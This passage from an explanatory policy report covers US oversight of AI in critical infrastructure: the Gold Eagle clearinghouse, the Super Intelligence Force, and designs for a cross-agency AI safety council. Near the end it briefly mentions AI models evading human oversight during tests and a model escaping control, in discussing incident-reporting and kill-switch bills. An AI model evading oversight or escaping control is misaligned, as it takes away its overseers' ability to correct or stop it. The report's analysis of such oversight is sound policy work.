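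4. The clearinghouse sends the fix, or advice on how to manage without one, to agencies and operators.

When Gold Eagle opened, officials were still building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks, The Record reported.

Gold Eagle can't require a researcher to report a flaw, a manufacturer to fix it or a water utility to install the fix. It imposes no reporting or licensing requirements, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains. After the June order, CISA issued civilian federal agencies a new directive on fixing flaws, but such directives generally don't apply to private companies, according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

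Gold Eagle also handles only software flaws. If a chlorine model has drifted, there may be no flaw to report, because its code may still be working as the vendor intended.

### Can Gold Eagle keep up?

A month after the launch, several experts told Cybersecurity Dive they doubted Gold Eagle would make much difference. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thinks removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if officials do it well. But she warned that the team handling cases in VINCE has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

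In a hypothetical case where 1,000 reports arrive each week and software discards 70 percent as duplicates or mistakes, people still have to deal with 300. If analysts can handle 100 a week, the backlog grows by 200 a week and reaches 2,000 after ten weeks. A new report then has to wait 20 weeks unless someone moves it to the front. Deciding which reports to handle first therefore matters even more than discarding the bad ones.

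Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is already somewhat out of date, because organizations have become better at recognizing them. He thinks the government has a more important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. A plant with a 20-year-old controller may never get a fix, but its staff can disconnect the controller from the internet if someone tells them to.

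The experts also disliked the choice of the Treasury to lead the project. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, so the department had some reason to be involved. But Moussouris pointed out that coordinating fixes isn't the Treasury's mission, and that it lacks the relationships with researchers that CISA has built over many years. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security company Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA and thinks the private sector is already doing the job well. He may be right about widely used software, which has plenty of people looking after it. His argument is weaker for industrial controllers, because a small plant often doesn't know which flaws affect its equipment, and the government has intelligence about which industries hackers are targeting.

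A collection of unfixed flaws is also a tempting target for thieves. In late November, a cyber incident hit systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The incident shows that Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, is a target too. It is not evidence that anyone reached the flaw reports, because VINCE runs at Carnegie Mellon.

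The government doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. The number of days between a report and an installed fix, and whether that number has fallen since July, would be more useful to know than a count of reports processed. The security company Mandiant found in March that fixes arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a way to exploit the flaw, so saving even a week would help. Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline early, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether Gold Eagle worked.

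### Why companies may stay silent

A company takes a risk when it reports a flaw in its own systems. If a bank tells Gold Eagle about a weakness in its payment software that nobody can fix yet, a regulator might ask why the bank is still using the software. If a thief later exploits the weakness, customers' lawyers could argue that the bank knew about it. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a similar warning from a cybersecurity lawyer. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies have few details about how the government would protect them (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

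Most of the protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A senior White House official said in July that without the law the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged", The Record reported. In September the House approved an extension only until December 11, 2026, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026). If the law lapses again, a company that reports a flaw may have to rely on its agreement with Gold Eagle for protection. A cautious lawyer could well advise waiting to report flaws until Congress settles the matter.

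### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The White House announced an accord with the AI industry at the same time. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

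Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump gave it the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country's lead in AI and protect Americans' interests (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It is also supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups.

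Public accounts of the Force don't describe any power to inspect companies or give them orders. Trump couldn't create such a power without a statute, but the members keep the powers of their own offices. Bessent's department includes the OCC, which examines national banks. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies but doesn't regulate any operator.

Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. CISA has staff who know how industrial equipment works, and it manages ANCHOR-CI, the new system of councils for operators. If the Force builds its own contacts with infrastructure companies, a utility may not know whether to call the Force or CISA about a dangerous AI update, and each may assume the other is dealing with it.

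There is a reasonable case for putting Clayton in charge. The NSA is an intelligence agency and runs part of the classified testing of models, so Clayton is well placed to combine the test results with intelligence about attackers. This would help much less with a forecasting model that has drifted, because no attacker is involved.

In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (2026), published shortly before the announcement, Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers asked for federal AI leadership with clear accountability. The Force at least gives the public one official, Clayton, to hold responsible, but that is hard to do without a published list of what the Force should achieve and by when.

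There is also a good argument for the administration's preference for cooperation. AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a model can be obsolete before an agency finishes writing a rule about it. Companies may also speak more freely to a partner than to a regulator. But cooperation works best when a company benefits from what officials want it to do, such as fixing a flaw in its own product, and much less well when most of the benefit goes to other people. The water utility in the earlier example had little financial reason to pay for safeguards that mostly protected its customers, and talks with the Force would not change that.

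### Outages and departures in November

The technology failures of November 2026 were an early test of the new arrangements. On November 18, the administration said it saw no sign of a coordinated cyberattack (White House, *No Indication of a Cyberattack*, 2026). Four days later, Clayton said that disruptions would continue because of updates to AI models and computing (Parks, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*, 2026).

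Clayton's forecast is plausible, since a single router installation had just grounded flights across the country. Operators could reduce the harm by coordinating, for example by agreeing not to install the same update on the same day. Oversight would also mean requiring each operator to test the update first. As far as the public accounts show, the Force can encourage operators to take these steps but can't require them to.

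CISA and the national cyber director's office also both had acting heads while the White House was reorganizing how it handles cybersecurity. Cairncross, whose office had helped with the June order, left in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). A permanent successor will need approval from the Senate, which Democrats will control from January. Trump's nomination of Michael LoSapio to lead CISA was also in trouble because one Republican and one Democratic senator had said they would place holds on it.

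Late that month, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort to modernize federal systems". The president can order agencies to replace their old computers, though they need money from Congress. He can't simply order a private railway or a city waterworks to do the same.

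### Rules for the government's own AI

The White House comes closer to oversight when federal agencies use AI themselves. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. The agency must then monitor the system, train the people who use it and ensure that a person can step in. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that don't meet the requirements.

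If the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the Hoover Dam, wanted an AI system to decide when to open a dam's gates, OMB's rules would require it to test the system first. A city that bought the same product for its own reservoir would have no duty to OMB, even if more people lived downstream. Each agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements for particular systems, which weakens OMB's oversight because the agency may be judging a project that its own leaders are keen to finish.

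A memorandum Trump signed on June 5, 2026, directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, has no similar requirement for the AI that operators adopt.

The Chief AI Officers Council, which OMB chairs, brings together the officials responsible for AI at each agency. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it the main place for agencies to coordinate their adoption of AI. An official from the Bureau of Reclamation could use the council to share a plan for testing dam controls with the Army Corps of Engineers, which also operates dams. The council doesn't oversee private or city-owned infrastructure, but if agencies published their test plans, a city with a similar dam could copy them.

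### The planned information-sharing center

The 2025 plan also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by DHS, to share information about AI security threats across the infrastructure sectors. Several industries already have similar centers, such as WaterISAC. The AI center's status is unclear. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor Wiley Rein's September 2026 guide to places where companies can share flaws found by AI mentions it. Its absence from the guide suggests that it wasn't yet open to companies, although a center focused on threats might not have belonged there.

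The center could do a different job from Gold Eagle, which deals with flaws in software. Suppose attackers were feeding false sensor readings to the same brand of chlorine controller in three states. The software might have no flaw that its manufacturer could fix, but other towns would still need to know about the attacks. The center couldn't order those towns to act, but a plant operator who received its warning could switch off the AI system and set the chlorine dose by hand.

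## How to design a cross-agency AI safety council

A fault in software that waterworks, banks and railways all use is harder to spot than a fault in equipment that only one sector uses, such as a chlorine controller, and a warning about it has to reach more sectors. No federal body clearly has the job of looking for faults shared across sectors. Some members of Congress, researchers and companies want to create such a body, but they disagree about what powers it should have.

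### The argument for a central council

The argument for a central council has four premises:

1. A few AI models, or parts of them, serve many sectors.
2. Agencies that each watch one sector can't see the failures that several sectors share.
3. A central body could see them.
4. The benefit would exceed the cost of duplicated work and slower decisions.

The first premise rests on the common-mode risk that Thapa and colleagues describe, which arises because otherwise unrelated companies may share training data, software libraries or update channels. But much of the AI that controls equipment is narrow and built for one industry, so a chlorine controller and a fraud filter may share little that could fail in both. Nobody appears to have measured this overlap across American infrastructure. The premise is probably true of cloud providers and large language models, but less certain for the small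 models that run machines.

The vendor will often notice a shared failure before any agency does, because customers in three industries will complain to it. But the vendor has a reason to keep quiet, and if the fault is in a part it bought from another company, it will hear only from its own customers.

Agencies could phone each other about AI problems, but a regulator that sees only its own sector's reports may have no reason to. Suppose that in each sector, some AI system has an unexplained problem on one day in 20. An energy regulator would see one about every three weeks and think little of it. If the problems are independent, the chance that power, banking and rail all have one on a given day is 1 in 8,000, or about once in 22 years. Someone who saw all three reports that day would have good reason to suspect a common cause.

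A council would watch 16 sectors rather than three. With the same numbers, at least three of the 16 would have trouble on the same day about once every 23 days by coincidence, so a council that only counted problems would waste most of its time. The council would need each report to name the product, the version and preferably the main components. This is one reason Thapa and colleagues want vendors to provide an AI bill of materials, a list of the parts in an AI system.

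The best objection to the third premise is that sector expertise matters more than a view across sectors. A grid engineer can tell a broken forecast from an unusual heat wave, while a generalist in Washington may not know what to ask. *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), guidance proposed by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators, applies a similar argument to FSOC itself. It would return to a 2019 policy of letting individual agencies deal with most risks because they "generally possess greater information and expertise". This is a strong argument against letting a council decide how to run a grid, but a much weaker one against letting it tell the grid's regulator that banks and railways have just installed the same update.

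Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) gives FSOC's budget for fiscal 2027 as $9.3 million. An AI council of that size would pay for itself if it prevented one billion-dollar failure a century. But that budget excludes the burden on operators, who already have many federal cybersecurity regulations to follow, and another form could distract a plant manager during an emergency. If the council also had to approve each update before release and took two weeks to do so, operators would be exposed for those two weeks to security flaws that already had fixes. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a council that collects reports and sends warnings, but probably false for one that approves updates.

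### The design choices

A council's legal basis may be a statute, an executive order or a department's general power to set up committees. This choice limits most other design choices, because a council usually needs a statute to require anything of private companies.

The council's powers can be advisory or binding. A useful option in between is for Congress to let the council make recommendations and require agencies to answer them. An agency may still refuse a recommendation, but it has to give reasons that reporters and lawmakers can judge.

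The council needs enough information to make recommendations. It may rely on voluntary disclosures, receive reports that the law requires, or have the power to subpoena documents. Subpoena power can help even if the council rarely uses it, because companies have less reason to refuse a request when they know a subpoena could follow.

Choosing members is difficult because many of the people who understand an AI product work for its maker, its customers or its competitors. A council can appoint outsiders as special government employees, who face conflict-of-interest rules that didn't apply to the AI Safety and Security Board's members. This reduces conflicts of interest, but the council may lose its best expert on a cloud outage because she works for the cloud provider.

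An infrastructure operator such as a railway will describe an embarrassing mistake to a council more freely in private, but other operators can't learn from the mistake unless somebody publishes it. A council can keep names and trade secrets confidential and still publish its findings.

It is easy to overlook a council's need for full-time staff, but members who meet four times a year can't process its incoming reports. If a council receives 300 reports a month and each takes half a day to read and check, it needs seven or eight full-time analysts for that work alone, before any investigations.

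A council that is going to criticize powerful people needs some protection from abolition. Congress can establish it by statute, give its members fixed terms, and fund it separately from the departments it may criticize.

Three federal bodies show how these choices work in practice.

| | FSOC | National Transportation Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2010 statute | Statutes of 1966 and 1974 | Executive order and section 871 |
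| Powers | Recommends; can place some companies under Federal Reserve supervision | Recommends | Recommended |
| Information | Regulators' data; a Treasury research office can subpoena financial companies | Subpoenas | Whatever companies volunteered |
| Members | Mostly the heads of financial regulators | Five full-time members, confirmed by the Senate | Up to 20 officials and outside experts |
| Publication | Minutes and a yearly report | Reports and most of the evidence | Reports, where possible |
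| Staff | A small office in the Treasury | About 400 | Support from CISA |
| Who can abolish it | Congress | Congress | The president or the Secretary of Homeland Security |

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American financial regulators each mostly oversaw one kind of company. The insurance group AIG had guaranteed mortgage investments for banks around the world, and no regulator understood how much depended on it until the government had to rescue it. In 2010, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), chaired by the Treasury Secretary, to look for risks like this.

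FSOC's strongest power is designation, which puts a nonbank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve and requires the agreement of two-thirds of FSOC's voting members, including the chair. FSOC designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge threw out its designation, partly because FSOC hadn't considered the cost. GE Capital sold off much of its business and persuaded FSOC to release it. FSOC had released the other two by the end of 2018, and it doesn't appear to have designated a nonbank company this way since.

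People disagree about whether this is a failure. GE Capital became less dangerous to the financial system, as intended, but few companies will worry about a power that FSOC no longer uses. Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would designate a company only if other methods had failed to address the risk and the benefits of designation justified the costs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the cost test is consistent with the MetLife ruling. FSOC was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Readout* (2026) of that month's meeting.

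An AI council could also copy the proposal's process for notifying regulators. In certain cases, FSOC would notify a regulator of a risk in writing and ask it to reply by a set date with the actions it proposes to take. The agency with the expertise would still make the decision, but it would find the problem harder to ignore.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) first listed AI as a risk in its December 2023 annual report (Insurance Journal, 2023). By December 2025, an AI working group was one of its four main areas of work, according to its minutes (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025). FSOC and the Treasury then held four meetings with industry. After the May meeting, the Treasury said the discussions would inform recommendations "to address barriers to innovation", while the working group looked for ways AI could promote stability and monitored possible risks (U.S.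 Treasury, 2026).

This change of emphasis is defensible, because a bank that is slow to adopt AI may be worse at catching fraud. Still, FSOC's history shows that a statute can protect a council's existence without protecting its agenda. The chair is a member of the president's cabinet, and what FSOC considers a threat has changed with the administration. The 2026 proposal treats regulations that hold back economic growth as a potential risk to financial stability.

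FSOC also couldn't do much about an AI vendor directly. It can designate only companies whose business is mainly financial, and a software company that sells to banks, railways and utilities probably isn't one.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticize the FAA without the department's permission. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same political party.

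After a plane crash, NTSB investigators collect the wreckage, records and witness accounts. They usually invite the airline and the manufacturer to contribute engineers, who know the equipment best, but keep out lawyers and insurers. The companies help establish the facts, and the NTSB writes the analysis. People who sue for damages can use the investigators' factual findings as evidence, but not the NTSB's final report. Most investigations take one to two years, but the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations sooner.

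The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't make anyone follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to each one within 90 days but may reject it. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have acted on more than 80 percent of its recommendations. That is a high rate for a body that can't write rules, but the figure counts easy and hard recommendations equally.

The NTSB first called for automatic protection like positive train control after a 1969 collision in Connecticut. Congress didn't require it until 2008, and railroads finished installing it in 2020. In the meantime, the NTSB investigated more than 150 accidents that it thought the technology could have prevented, in which more than 300 people died. Railroads had objected to the cost, and the NTSB had no power to overrule them.

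The NTSB has already investigated failures of automated driving. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB blamed the safety driver for being distracted by a phone, but also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little to stop its drivers from becoming complacent. It asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from companies testing such cars, but NHTSA left them voluntary.

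This kind of investigation would suit AI in other infrastructure because it can connect a software fault to the staffing and management decisions that made it dangerous. Knowing when to start would be harder, because a model that has made forecasts slightly worse for three months is much less noticeable than a plane crash.

Even the NTSB's legal protection has limits, and a president who can replace its members may not need to abolish it. By statute, a president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the board's vice chair, in May 2025.

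### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was meant to investigate major cyberattacks as the NTSB investigates crashes, but without the NTSB's powers. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) describes a purely advisory body. CISA's director appointed its members and could ask it to start a review. Its members included officials from six departments and agencies, and experts from private companies who served as special government employees.

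The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews. In the first, in 2022, it examined a flaw in Log4j, free software that programmers had built into a great many products, and warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or more. The second, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had tricked their way into large companies.

The board built its reputation with its third review, which examined a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China had read messages belonging to senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had a poor security culture. Microsoft soon announced that it would tie part of its top executives' pay to security. The board could not order this change, but Microsoft could not easily ignore a clear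 public report from credible people.

Microsoft had cooperated, and the board would have struggled if it hadn't. In 2023, DHS asked Congress to write the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither. The board's independence was also doubtful, because a board full of officials may not be eager to investigate a failure of government. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered several federal agencies, but it studied Log4j instead.

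When DHS dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, they had just begun to examine how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks, and they never published a report on it. The telephone companies and federal agencies can still study the attack, but each sees only part of it and has little reason to publish its own mistakes.

### One bad update, five kinds of council

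Suppose a vendor sells a small component that other programs use to forecast the next few hours. A power company, a bank and a railway each own software that contains it. One night, the vendor sends out an update with a simple fault that shifts some timestamps by an hour.

The power company's forecast now puts the evening peak at 7 p.m. instead of 6 p.m., so too few power plants are ready. The bank's fraud filter blocks thousands of legitimate payments because they fall outside customers' usual hours. The railway's dispatch software sends trains to passing tracks at the wrong times. The signals still prevent collisions, but freight backs up for 200 miles.

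Nobody broke in, so this isn't a cyber incident under the 2022 reporting law. The bank may have to tell its regulator within 36 hours under a separate rule on computer failures. All three companies could fix the problem by restoring the previous version, but each will probably spend hours checking its own data first. The table assumes that Congress has given subpoena power to the statutory council and the investigator, and that companies must report serious AI failures to the council within a day.

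| Form | Who learns of it | Who can compel data | Who can order a fix | Who publishes the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Its members, probably from the news | Nobody on the board | Nobody on the board | The board, if the Secretary agrees |
| Operators' council | Other members, perhaps within hours | Nobody | Nobody, but members can agree to undo the update | Probably nobody |
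| White House task force | Officials, once agencies tell them | Member agencies that already have the power | The same agencies, within their own sectors | The White House, if it chooses |
| Statutory council | Council staff, within a day | The council | Sector regulators, after a warning from the council | The council, as the law requires |
| Independent investigator | Investigators, once the failure is public | The investigator | Nobody; the investigator recommends | The investigator, as the law requires |

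An advisory board like the one DHS closed in 2025 would contribute almost nothing on the day of an incident, though six months later it might write good advice about staggering updates.

An operators' council would be the fastest if it worked. Under ANCHOR-CI, a cross-sector council could include all three companies. One of them could message the other members to ask whether they had trouble after last night's update, which might save the companies a day. But a small railway that isn't a member wouldn't get the message, and no rule would require anyone to explain the failure publicly.

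A White House task force such as the Super Intelligence Force could phone the vendor's chief executive, who would probably take the call. In the first hours, that may well work better than a subpoena. But the task force would first have to know that the three failures were connected, and its members' agencies don't regulate the railway or the power company.

The statutory council would have the three reports by Wednesday, each naming the same component. It could make the vendor hand over its customer list, then warn every customer, including companies that hadn't noticed anything wrong. An independent investigator would start later but ask better questions, such as why the vendor's tests missed the fault and why three companies let an outsider change their software overnight without a trial.

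The statutory council can't order the vendor to withdraw the update, because an order that every sector must obey could itself cause a shared failure. If the update had also closed a serious security hole, ordering everyone back to the old version would reopen that hole in all three industries at once. A bank might accept that risk for a day even if a railway wouldn't. It seems safer to let sector regulators give the orders and require them to answer the council's warning quickly. Some would need new powers, since few can give orders to a software vendor.

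### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

Every form of council depends on someone reporting the failure. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House in June. According to PYMNTS, Moran's bill would require developers of certain models to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering a dangerous incident, such as a model trying to evade human oversight. Commerce would have to tell Congress about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The bill would cover the kind of break-in that happened during tests in 2026, but probably not the bad update, because that program got the time wrong and wasn't evading oversight.

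A voluntary scheme could have a wider scope. Under the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, NIST would consult CISA and set up a national database of AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, according to a summary from the House Science Committee Republicans. The bad update would qualify if someone chose to report it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a similar voluntary hub, modeled partly on aviation reporting systems.

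Voluntary reporting can miss a shared fault because spotting one takes reports from at least two companies. If each of the three companies has a 30 percent chance of reporting, at least two will report only about 22 percent of the time. If the law required reports and each company had a 90 percent chance of complying, at least two would report about 97 percent of the time. Voluntary reporting works well in aviation partly because pilots who promptly report an honest mistake can often avoid a penalty. An AI scheme would need to offer companies something comparable.

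### Proposals for boards, audits and emergency powers

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November, during a run of technology outages, lawmakers from both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI failures. Its ability to improve on the Cyber Safety Review Board would depend largely on whether it could compel evidence and whether a Secretary could abruptly dismiss its members.

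The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). If a system could cause catastrophic harm, DHS could order its developer to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. This emergency power could matter a great deal if a model escaped control. But shutting down a model that hospitals and utilities depended on would disrupt them all at once, so DHS would need to know which ones relied on it before giving the order.

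Other proposals focus on checking models before they fail. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill would set up a confidential channel for incident reports but give whistleblowers no protection when they use it. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory audits and for binding standards set by the government rather than by the companies.

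Cilluffo and Sellers go further and want independent evaluators stationed inside the leading AI companies, with about as much access as employees have. NIST would write criteria with the sector agencies. Companies would have to preserve evidence of serious incidents and report them quickly to the affected organizations as well as the government. A power company that has received a bad update, for example, needs to know about it more urgently than Congress does. Cilluffo and Sellers also think a new organization will achieve little without clear authority, which matters more to them than whether the job goes to a new body or an existing one.

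Saparning would replace the council with a digital certificate for each use of an AI system, which the issuer could revoke. Operators could check the certificate automatically, so a revocation would reach the power company, the bank and the railway at the same time. As with a central order, however, one mistaken revocation could stop all three.

At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a cabinet department for AI as part of a bill to ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A department could hire more experts than any council, but the objection about sector expertise still applies, since most of the people who understand grids and railways would work elsewhere.

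Financial and technology companies have mostly asked for cooperation. At the Treasury's roundtable in April, participants saw benefits in groups that would share data on AI-related cyber risks across sectors (U.S. Treasury, 2026). In May they recommended cross-sector partnerships with the government and asked regulators to start discussing who is liable when AI agents buy and sell things. These groups could resemble the operators' council in the example, acting quickly but saying nothing afterward.

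None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that at a House hearing that month, Democrats signaled they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire and have to be reintroduced.
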